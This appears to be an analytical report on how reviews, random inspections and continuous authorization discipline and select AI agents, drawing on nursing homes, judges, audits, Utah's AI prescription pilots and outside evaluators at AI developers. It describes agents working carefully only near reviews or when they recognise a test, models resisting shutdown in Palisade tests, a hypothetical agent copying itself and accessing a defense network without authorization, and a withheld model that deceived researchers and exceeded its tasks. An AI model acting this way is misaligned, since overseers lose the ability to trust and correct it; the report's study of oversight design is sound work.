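Achim and Knoepfle suggest that an organization could make random inspections credible by assigning the planning and the inspecting to different people, or by keeping records that outsiders can verify. A company can also have software pick the dates at random and suspend the AI agent's access to the bank account until a clerk has recorded the result of the check. The agent must not be able to see the dates in advance, for example in the clerk's calendar, or the random schedule may surprise it no more than a fixed one would.

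### What nursing homes do between inspections

US nursing homes receive unannounced inspections about once a year and at most 15 months apart. About three quarters of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, so a home inspected two months ago has little reason to expect another soon. Researchers usually see how firms behave only during inspections, but *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) follows nursing homes from week to week, combining daily payroll records with information about care, such as the use of antipsychotic drugs, into a single measure of effort.

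A home's effort jumps during the week of its inspection. It stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It is low and flat in the middle of the cycle, then climbs again as the next inspection becomes likely. Homes in states with shorter cycles raise their effort sooner, which suggests they are responding to the risk of inspection rather than to something else that changes over a year.

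Patients' survival follows the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation goes with 5.4 percent lower mortality, although effort typically rises by only a small fraction of a standard deviation over a cycle. Admitting healthier patients at some points in the cycle does not appear to explain the pattern, because Gandhi and colleagues found no change in patients' predicted survival based on their age, diagnoses and other characteristics on admission.

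The researchers modeled how a home weighs effort against the benefit of doing well if inspectors arrive. They then used the model to compare different schedules with the same number of inspections in simulation.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current, partly predictable | 886 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
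| Fully predictable | 771 | 56.3% |

Making inspections unpredictable would save about as many lives as holding 10 percent more inspections. Gandhi and colleagues had put the figure at 12 percent in a 2025 version of their paper. Effort rises quickly when the risk of inspection goes from zero to small, and more slowly after that, so a small constant risk produces more effort than a large risk near the end of the cycle.

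Little information is lost, partly because nearly half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which the regulator is assumed to know already in the model. The rest fades quickly. By the model's estimates, half of a change in quality is gone after about 13 weeks, so the results of even a punctual annual inspection are out of date for most of the year.

These are simulations of a schedule that no nursing home has experienced. They assume that the model can predict how homes would respond to a constant risk of inspection from how they respond to a rising one, and that more effort causes the better survival. The direction of the result is more certain than the estimate of 92 additional lives saved, because homes were observed to reduce their effort after inspections, which leaves obvious room for improvement.

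Even a short warning can reduce the number of violations inspectors find. Los Angeles inspectors often visit several restaurants or other food businesses in the same hotel or food court on one day, so all but the first probably see them coming. On other days they visit only one business there. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found that these surprise visits uncovered 7.75 percent more violations and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind.

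Window dressing may do less harm to selection than to discipline. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nursing homes responded strongly to an inspection, but nearly all of the changes ended as soon as it was over. The resulting ratings are unlikely to reflect a home's normal quality, yet they still predict which homes are better. A manager could likewise learn which of two AI agents is better from a review that both had prepared for, but she should not expect either to perform as well during the rest of the term.

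### Judges and mayors before a known date

Officials usually know election dates years ahead. Pennsylvania trial judges face a vote every ten years on whether to keep them, with no opponent on the ballot. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. Judges gave significantly longer sentences when they were closer to the vote. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to this effect, an average of about 30 to 45 days per case.

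They argue that judges give little weight to the next vote early in a term because it is far away. Later, a judge has more to fear from a lenient sentence than from a harsh one, because voters hear from the police, victims' groups and reporters about released offenders who commit another crime. Judges in the same district do not all face the vote in the same year, so a general trend toward harsher sentencing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

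If voters reward excessive punishment, an approaching vote can therefore make pandering worse. Likewise, an AI agent whose manager rewards punctuality might skip more delivery records late in a term than early in it. Random checks would remove that pattern but not correct what the manager rewards.

The date of an audit also matters for elected officials, because voters can act on the findings only at an election. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) studied repeated audits of municipal governments in Puerto Rico. Corruption was considerably lower where the audit came in time for an election. But in later audits the same municipalities were no less corrupt than others, although their mayors had won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose "responsive but corruptible" politicians.

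This resembles the mimicking in the invoice example. The timely audit disciplined mayors for a while, but it did not reveal which of them would behave well without one. An earlier paper, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2011), gives a theoretical reason to expect worse conduct afterwards, since an official whose reputation has improved is likely to take more for himself in the next term. A manager who relaxes her checks after one excellent review may give an AI agent the same opportunity.

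Brazil chose municipalities for audit by lottery, so mayors could not prepare for a known date. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and raised the chance of later legal action by 20 percent. They compared municipalities that had already been audited with those that had not, but all of them faced the lottery. The 8 percent therefore leaves out any deterrent effect the lottery had on all mayors from the start.

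Past audits changed conduct even though they did not make the next draw more likely to pick the same town. A 2017 version of *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* offers an explanation. Mayors could work out the odds in any given lottery, but they did not know how many lotteries the government would hold, and an audit may have led them to think future audits were more likely. Deterrence depends on the risk an official perceives, which may differ from the real one.

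A company can tell its AI agent the probability of a check. This may be necessary because an agent that starts each session without memory of the last check cannot learn the odds from experience. The company should state the odds truthfully, since an agent that can read old logs may be able to count the checks.

### When the reviewer has a complete log

A nursing home inspector sees mainly how the home operates that week, but a finance manager can read what her AI agent did on day 2 as easily as what it did on day 89. An agent that becomes careful on day 80 still has 79 careless days in its record, so it gains little by improving just before a review. This no longer holds if the manager ignores some of those days or gives the final weeks extra weight, as voters do.

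An agent gives less weight to distant consequences, even when the log is complete. On day 1 of a fixed term, the review has a weight of 0.41, so an agent that needs a weight of 0.5 to carry out its checks will skip them, even though it knows the manager will eventually see every check it skipped.

She could shorten the delay by having software check a random sample of each day's invoices overnight and lower the payment limit the next morning. The weight would then be close to 1 throughout the term, and the periodic review would mainly catch problems the overnight check misses, such as a pattern across months or a late complaint.

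Alternatively, she could make early lapses count for more. With a discount rate of 1 percent a day, a skipped check on day 1 would have to count about two and a half times as much as one on day 90 to have the same effect on the agent. This only works if the penalty at the review can vary in size. If the only penalty is dismissal at the review for skipping more than five checks, an agent that has skipped six by day 30 has no reason to be careful for the remaining 60 days. A payment limit that falls with every skipped check preserves some incentive, as does a rule that dismisses the agent as soon as it skips a sixth check.

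It might even be enough for the agent not to know how much of the term has passed. For such an agent, the next fixed review is 45 days away on average and has a constant weight of 0.66. Random checks at the same frequency have a weight of only 0.53, because they sometimes leave very long gaps. But an AI agent that handles invoices sees dates all day, so the manager would have to keep the review dates secret, which is difficult because a regular 90-day cycle is easy to find in old records.

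All these calculations assume that the agent cares about the review and discounts it for each day of delay, but a language model may not do either. An agent that cares about renewal but does not discount within a term would be equally careful on day 1 and day 90 under a fixed schedule, so the manager would gain nothing from randomizing.

The manager can use the log to test whether the timing of reviews affects the agent's effort. If the prospect of review affects the agent and it discounts the future, it should skip fewer checks as the review approaches. A busy month-end could produce a similar pattern, so a company with several copies of the agent should give them different review dates, much as Pennsylvania's judges face voters in different years. If each copy skips fewer checks as its own review approaches, shorter delays before review or random checks should help. If not, there is no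 sign that timing affects effort, and the manager can choose the dates that give her the most useful information, usually fixed ones with an extra review whenever someone changes the agent.

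## Whether the agent renewed is the agent that was reviewed

A finance manager who renews an AI agent because of its record assumes that it will behave next term as it did last term. Models of elections usually make the same assumption about politicians. For example, Kartik and colleagues' result that a good type of politician eventually stays in office holds only if a politician's type never changes. This simplification is reasonable for a senator but less so for an AI agent, whose type can change overnight.

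### How change reduces the value of a clean record

In the invoice example, an AI agent that passes a review is conscientious with probability 0.75 if no opportunists mimic, compared with 0.5 for a new agent. Suppose that between terms the agent has a probability p of changing so much that it is effectively a random draw from the market. The probability that the renewed agent is conscientious is then 0.75(1 − p) + 0.5p, or 0.75 − 0.25p. The same reasoning applies after each further pass.

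| Chance of a change between terms | Conscientious next term, after one pass | After two passes in a row | Limit after many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the chance of a change is one half, a manager who has seen ten clean terms knows hardly more than one who has seen two.

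Changing an agent also makes a bad record less informative about how it will behave. An agent that fails a review is conscientious with probability 0.125, but if a thorough change is certain to follow, that probability returns to 0.5. The manager then gains nothing by replacing the agent, and a vendor who promises that the next version will fix the problem has a fair argument for keeping the contract. Frequent changes therefore weaken discipline as well as selection, because an opportunist that fails a review can expect to stay.

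The table is pessimistic in one respect, since a new version usually shares something with the old one. If half of all terms end with an upgrade, but three in five upgrades leave the agent's relevant habits intact, the chance that a term ends with a change in those habits is only 0.2.

### New models, new memories and new tasks

A new model is the most obvious threat to the value of a record, since even neighboring versions can behave differently, as Affonso found with cooperation games. If the vendor installs a new model on day 60, the manager should judge it by the last 30 days. Those days include about 1,000 of the term's 3,000 invoices, more than enough to draw a sample of 50 that can distinguish careful from careless work. The shorter record is less useful for finding rare acts, and suppliers may not yet have complained about recent payments. She could also run both versions on the same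 200 old invoices, with the bank disconnected, and examine the cases where their results differ.

Changes to memory, instructions and tools are usually smaller but more frequent, and an AI agent may make some of them itself. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari proposes a design for adjusting an agent's authority as evidence changes. He gives the example of a trading agent that practices with simulated money and uses the experience to rewrite its memory, its rules for assigning work and its method of placing orders. The underlying model, the owner and the broker's credentials stay the same, and the agent may well have improved. But earlier tests examined the old method of placing orders, so Shajari would have the agent's authority reassessed. It might continue to analyze stocks while a person approved its live trades.

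If this rule applied to every small change, some agents would have no usable record. An invoice agent that updates its memory after each payment is never exactly the agent the manager reviewed, so she has to decide which changes could affect the conduct she cares about. A supplier's new telephone number probably doesn't matter, but a note that one supplier's deliveries "are always fine" matters a great deal, because it could lead the agent to stop opening that supplier's delivery records.

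The agent can also stay the same while its work changes. Suppose the company buys a business in Brazil and the agent begins to receive invoices in Portuguese. Its record is still accurate but is weak evidence of how well the agent will recognize a Brazilian forgery. Shajari calls such evidence valid but no longer applicable.

Renewal can change the agent's task. If the manager raises the payment limit from $10,000 to $20,000, she relies on a record that contains no payment above $10,000. Shajari similarly argues that success with simulated money supports claims about a trading agent's strategy but is weaker evidence about live markets, where the agent's own orders can move prices. He recommends moving from simulation to small, closely monitored trades before granting full authority. Widening an agent's authority thus requires more evidence than leaving it unchanged.

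### One model running as thousands of copies

Some kinds of evidence are much easier to collect when many companies use copies of the same agent. If a company has one bad payment among 3,000 invoices and checks 100 of them, it has about a 3 percent chance of finding it. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI agent, each checks ten invoices, and the agent makes a bad payment once in 3,000 invoices on average. Together they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The companies benefit only if they share what they find and their agents are similar enough for one company's finding to be relevant to the others.

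The similarity between copies is also a danger. If a forged invoice has a 1 percent chance of fooling each of 1,000 human clerks, and their mistakes are independent, about ten will pay it. If it has the same chance of fooling an AI agent, and all 1,000 copies react alike, there is a 99 percent chance that none will pay it and a 1 percent chance that all of them will. The expected number of payments is the same, but a criminal who finds a forgery that works can use it against every copy. Real copies would fall between these extremes because they receive different instructions, keep different memories and can respond differently even to the same invoice.

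Selection also requires a replacement that differs from the agent that failed its review. An agent drawn at random from the market is conscientious with probability 0.5, but another copy of the failed agent is conscientious with probability 0.125, the same as the original. The manager has to choose a different model, or at least change the instructions or tools that caused the failure.

What she should conclude from a review can depend on whether she should treat copies as one agent. Suppose she runs ten copies, and nine pass and one fails. If the copies have separate types, the one that failed is conscientious with probability 0.125, and she should replace it. If all ten have the same type and their luck is independent, the probability that it is conscientious is above 0.999, because nine passes far outweigh one failure. The failed copy was then almost certainly unlucky, and replacing it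 would achieve nothing.

### What should count as one agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two identity problems. Thin identity connects an AI agent's action to the person or organization responsible for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the system whose conduct it is meant to change. A company that knows which vendor supplied its invoice agent has solved the thin problem but perhaps not the thick one.

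They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't restrain Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly accept the punishment while Betty carries on, so a penalty has to reach both. The right way to count the twins depends on their goals, even though their bodies are the same in both cases.

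What a reviewer should count as one agent may therefore differ between discipline and selection. Suppose the only goal of each copy of the invoice agent is to finish its own invoices. Closing one copy's account is then no threat to the others, so they are separate agents for discipline. But all the copies came from the same model and instructions, so one copy's carelessness is evidence about the rest, and they are close to being one agent for selection.

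If copies share a goal, dismissing one may hardly matter to any of them. Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being switched off, and did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. The effect was fairly small, but it suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own. To discipline such an agent, a manager would have to threaten all its copies at once.

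These boundaries are hard to draw in practice. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household AI agent that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out a group of smaller models. Three months later, federal agents arrive to ask about unauthorized access to a defense contractor's network, and the smaller models no longer exist. A finance manager who opens a 90-day log could find that most of the agents in it lasted for one invoice. Other agents last for years while their models, instructions and memories change piece by piece, with no obvious point at which the old agent ends. Two systems may also behave alike while pursuing different goals, so observing their behavior does not establish whether they are the same agent.

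Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and every official action would need the A-corp's digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have an incentive to protect the company's money and computing power, so they would share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong systems would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave, in the long run, like single agents that respond to legal penalties.

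An A-corp would give a reviewer a lasting name to attach a record to, and an entity to hold responsible after a short-lived copy is gone. But it could replace all its models the day after a renewal, and the renewal would then rest on the conduct of models it no longer uses. The proposal relies on competition to prevent this, but competition might take many terms to remove a bad A-corp, so a finance manager would still want to know when the models change.

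### Authority that changes with the evidence

A company can reconsider an agent's authority whenever something important changes, instead of waiting for day 90. In Shajari's design, the system collects evidence about the agent and checks whether each piece is still valid and applies to present conditions. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims, such as that the agent trades safely without supervision. The owner's policy determines the agent's current authority from the supported claims, up to a ceiling the owner has set.

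Shajari tested this with a program for AI trading agents connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000 in normal market conditions. When the test switched to unfamiliar conditions, the agent and its earlier test results stayed the same, but those results no longer supported the claim that it could trade safely on its own. The system cut the limit to $1,000 and withdrew permission for live trading, so the agent could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its authority when conditions returned to normal.

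Orders approved before such a change are particularly dangerous because they may still be waiting in a queue. The system therefore numbers each new state of the agent's authority and marks every approved order with the number current at approval. In Shajari's example, an order approved under number 41 is still in the queue when the number changes to 42, and the gateway to the broker should refuse it. His test left out the queue and sent an outdated order directly to the gateway, which refused it before it reached the simulated broker.

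Two other tests show how much the agent's authority depends on people's choices. Changing a dashboard's color theme did not change that authority, because nobody had listed the theme as something the evidence depended on. When two owners faced the same unfamiliar market with the same evidence, the cautious owner's policy ended live trading, while the other's allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

The experiments covered only trading, and Shajari designed the system, the program and the tests himself. The experiments show that the program follows its rules in the cases he chose, but not how often it would make the right decision in a real market or whether it would do better than other systems that update permissions continuously. A real broker that ignored the authority numbers could still carry out an order if the agent's authority changed just after the order left the gateway.

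This arrangement has mixed effects on the incentives of an AI agent that values its authority. Cutting that authority after bad conduct can discipline the agent, and happens sooner than a review on day 90. But a market shock can trigger a cut however well the agent has behaved, and an agent that expects many such cuts has less reason to maintain a good record. Outsiders might also trigger cuts on purpose. Shajari warns that an attacker could repeatedly supply alarming evidence to keep an agent from working. A dishonest supplier could try this with the invoice agent, hoping that a hurried clerk would take over.

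### Ongoing authorization in US federal agencies

US federal agencies have moved from fixed terms toward continuous authorization for ordinary computer systems. A senior official must accept a system's security risk before it starts operating, and agencies used to have to repeat this process every three years. In 2014, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to replacing this cycle. The three-year rule was then 14 years old, and many agencies had been slow to abandon it, according to GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule*.

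NIST has since moved the advice in *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) into Revision 2 of its risk management framework, published in December 2018. This revision relies more on continuous monitoring than the previous one and adds a separate task for ongoing authorization (NIST, 2021). The other main text is Circular A-130, revised in July 2016, in which the White House budget office tells agencies to move eligible systems to ongoing authorization and to reauthorize systems "on a time- or event-driven basis" according to how much risk they will accept.

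Reviews therefore still follow a schedule. Under Revision 2, which Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* quotes, an official sets how often to reconsider the risk instead of an end date for the authorization. Events can also prompt an earlier decision. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, exempts systems in its program from the three-year cycle but requires a new authorization after a significant change or a serious security breach, according to its *Ongoing Authorization (OA) Program*.

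Removing the end date also changes what happens when nobody acts. The invoice agent loses access on day 90 unless the manager renews it, but a system without an end date can presumably keep running if a review is late. This makes it important that monitoring works, so Circular A-130 requires agencies to have robust monitoring programs before any system becomes eligible. As part of these programs, agencies must know about and control changes that could affect security.

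Someone also has to decide which changes are significant. In 2009, when NIST was considering examples of such changes for an earlier revision, Walter Houser objected in a comment preserved in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009). He wrote that many agencies had concluded that no change was significant, largely to avoid reauthorization, and he feared that a stricter definition would lead agencies to delay valuable upgrades for the same reason. An AI vendor might likewise describe a new model as a minor update, or postpone a security fix until after renewal. The company using the agent could reduce the temptation by making reviews quick after small changes and by checking for itself which model is running.

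The federal experience is a useful precedent for handling changes, but weaker evidence about whether review disciplines an agent's behavior. The rules are mainly for checking whether a system's protections still work. They were not designed for a system that might behave better because it expects a review.

### What triggers miss

A trigger works only if somebody or something detects the change. Shajari acknowledges that his system leaves an agent's old authority in place until monitoring reports a change and the system processes it. A change could go undetected if a vendor updates a model without telling its customers, or if an employee edits the agent's instructions and forgets to record it.

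An agent's conduct can also drift when nobody has changed its code. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can become unsafe while staying within its permissions. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42 percent, with the decline typically starting after 73 interactions. If real agents deteriorated at anything like that rate, a 90-day review would come far too late, but the speed of any decline in real use would depend on the agent and the task.

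Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing an agent's recent actions with its earlier pattern and tightening its limits when the two diverge. They also look for sequences of steps that each seem harmless, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. They have built software for this but have not yet measured how well it works. In the invoice example, the comparison should detect a change in habits. The agent handles about 33 invoices a day, so if apparent skipped checks rose from 1 to 10 percent, they would go from about one every three days to about three a day. The comparison would not detect that an agent had become willing to make one fraudulent payment a year.

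Triggers help even if they miss some changes. Suppose half of all terms are followed by a thorough change in the agent, and triggers catch four in five of these changes. If no trigger has fired, the chance of a hidden change is one in six, and an agent that passed its last review is conscientious with probability 0.71. Without triggers, that probability would be 0.63.

Perfect detection would raise it only to 0.75. The remaining quarter are opportunists that passed by luck and have not changed, so looking for changes cannot identify them. An AI agent may have been willing from the start to pay a forged invoice when a delivery record is missing at month-end, but not have met that situation yet. It may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Shajari notes that evidence from such an agent can be genuine, recent and gathered under the right conditions, and still make the agent look safer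 than it is. His design does not yet account for this. The manager therefore needs to keep examining real invoices on dates that do not depend on any change, and to test the agent on situations missing from its record.

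## Review arrangements in use and whom they discipline

The renewal decision on day 90 may not influence the AI agent that pays invoices, but the vendor who sells the agent wants the contract renewed and can change how it behaves by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or restricting its tools. A review can therefore lead to more careful work even if the prospect of renewal influences no model, because the vendor expects the review and prepares for it. In that case the finance manager disciplines the vendor and only selects among models.

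The condition c ≤ δV(qH − qL) is easier to apply to a vendor than to a model, since the vendor counts its gains in money. Suppose a customer pays the vendor $20,000 a term, δ is 0.9, and careful and careless agents pass review with the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Counting only the next term, a careful agent is worth an extra 0.9 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $10,800, to the vendor. If making the agent careful would take $1 million of engineering, one customer's review would not justify the expense. But the same work improves the agent for every customer, so 93 customers who review equally well would be enough.

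Companies, evaluators and governments already use several kinds of review, and most of the consequences fall on people and firms.

| Arrangement | What reviewers examine | When | Who reviews | What follows from failure | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's acne-prescription pilot | An AI system's prescriptions | Before issue, then afterwards, then by sample | Physicians, with state audits | No advance to the next stage, or a return to full physician approval | The company and its physicians |
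| METR staff inside Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Continuing access, with published reports | METR | Public criticism | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Subjects agreed with each assessor | During each assessment | Four outside organizations | Public criticism | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Risks from its own models | Every three to six months | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic decides | Anthropic |
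| OpenAI's release tests | A new model | Before release | OpenAI | No release | OpenAI |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | After a substantial modification, and when a certificate expires | The provider or an outside body | No access to the market, or a fine | The provider |

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah lets some companies temporarily use AI systems for work that state rules reserve for licensed professionals. The first period lasts at most 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office decides on each extension and can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

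Nolla Health's system, which prescribes acne treatments, started under these rules in autumn 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The state's general description of such pilots is stricter than this at first, with two independent physicians approving each prescription, but looser later, with weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10 percent.

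The early stages could easily miss rare errors. If the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that it makes none with the first 100 patients, and a 61 percent chance that it makes none with the next 500. The limits on the system's authority therefore matter a great deal. It can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

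To advance, companies must achieve required results as well as reach set numbers of patients. Legion Health, whose system refills existing prescriptions, must reach more than 98 percent agreement with a physician on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. If physicians would reject 1 percent of the system's recommendations, it has a 0.89 probability of passing the first test; at 3 percent, the probability is 0.13. The second test is much harder, with a passing probability of 0.46 at a rejection rate of 1 percent and 0.97 at 0.5 percent.

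Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of good care, because physicians disagree with one another. In early results from Doctronic, another company that refills prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the AI system about as often as they agreed among themselves, according to a State of Utah presentation. If two good physicians would differ on 1 percent of requests, even an excellent system could easily fail Legion's second test. That would give a company a reason to train its system to predict what the reviewing physician will say.

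A company might raise its share of completed prescriptions by handling difficult cases that it should refer to a person. Utah's agreements remove this incentive by counting a referral as correct behavior. Similarly, in an experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Gemini models took fewer shortcuts when they had an approved way to report an obstacle.

### What the companies and physicians stand to lose

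Nolla earns little from the pilot. Its service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), so 500 patients paying that price would bring in about $30,000 a year. Nolla presumably has more to gain from permission to treat many more people, in Utah and elsewhere. Utah uses the pilots to decide whether to change its rules permanently, so a company still has something to gain in its third and last year, when no further extension is possible. Review can therefore discipline a company in that year more than elections can discipline a governor in a last term, provided that the company's record influences the new rules.

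The physicians have longer-lasting careers at stake, since every prescription goes out under a physician's license and that physician remains subject to the ordinary standards of the profession. Harmed patients can still sue. After a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review until the state is satisfied, which makes its service slower and more expensive.

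However, some reviewers have reasons to want Nolla's pilot to succeed. Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing it, is also the company's chief medical advisor. That position gives him a reason to be lenient, even though his license gives him a reason to be strict. The state reduces the problem by auditing the key figures itself and having outside organizations examine records of the system's decisions.

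The state must also be willing to act on what it learns. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking that Doctronic's pilot be suspended immediately. They objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatments for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, defended the arrangement as a controlled test.

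The state kept the pilot but changed its terms. Doctronic's system could originally work with less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. It now has to complete 250 within each group of medicines before supervision is reduced for that group. This is a sensible correction, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about a different kind of drug. The state also removed two drugs from the list and arranged for outsiders to verify the company's data. These changes burden the company, though much less than losing the pilot would.

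### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest AI developers have begun to give outside reviewers access to their offices or internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

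Continuing access makes it harder for a developer to be careful only while under review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a four-week window, and a developer could in principle be unusually careful for that long. Evaluators with continuing access can "watch models take shape in training", as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts it, and speak directly to employees.

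These evaluators examine the conduct of people as well as models. They can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and how it decides to release a model, so their work could discipline the staff who make those decisions. But they cannot withdraw a model or end a company's authority to build one, so any penalty has to come from readers of the reports, such as customers who leave or governments that intervene.

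In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) considers METR too small and too close to the industry to be a check on Anthropic. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also objects to the comparison Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has drawn with supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

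This last objection is the most serious, but ending the access after a harsh report would be public, and many people would read it as an admission. Anthropic could more easily narrow the access gradually. Publishing the terms of access would help, since METR could then report any changes in those terms.

Money could also weaken independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A firm investing that much has reason to want its role renewed, and Gersen and Stephenson's model predicts that an overseer in this position will agree too often with the party it oversees. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

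### What vetoes and redactions do to a report

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed at the top of its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a favorable report less informative, because readers cannot tell how many unfavorable ones were never published.

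Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and find serious problems in 50, and developers veto publication of 40 of the 50 critical reports. Readers then see 60 reports, 83 percent of them favorable, and would be badly misled if they did not know about the other 40 reviews. Announcing every review before it starts would protect readers even where the developer keeps a veto, because a missing report would be a warning and the developer would gain little from blocking it.

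Redaction raises a similar problem within a single report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

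Readers therefore know that something important is missing. But METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who examined it might reach a different conclusion. Without access to it, the public has to trust the judgment of six evaluators. A second evaluator with the same access could test that judgment without exposing the information to competitors.

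### Developers' own risk reports

Under the responsible scaling policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. OpenAI publishes its main safety findings on a model when it releases the model. Neither kind of report carries a fixed penalty. Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026), so the company itself decides what to do about a worrying report.

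Outside review has changed what these reports contain. METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then prepared an updated review and expected the public version of the report to change accordingly. This is correction after a review, whereas discipline would mean that Anthropic argued its case better in the next report because it expected METR to read it.

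In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic meant as an early warning. Two reports are too few to establish whether the company's reasoning has become more careful, especially since METR had far more access to internal data the second time.

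Delay weakens these reviews. METR published its disagreement on November 5, 113 days after the date the assessment applied to. If a developer replaces its best model every few months, a review may come out when the model it covers no longer matters much. The review can still discipline the developer, because the same people will write the next report.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

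OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was an evaluation gate, not a periodic review, because the model had no record with customers. It worked as selection in that it kept a worse type out of use. Withholding the model was fairly easy because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Customers missed out on an improvement, particularly in working without human help, but they still had a model to use.

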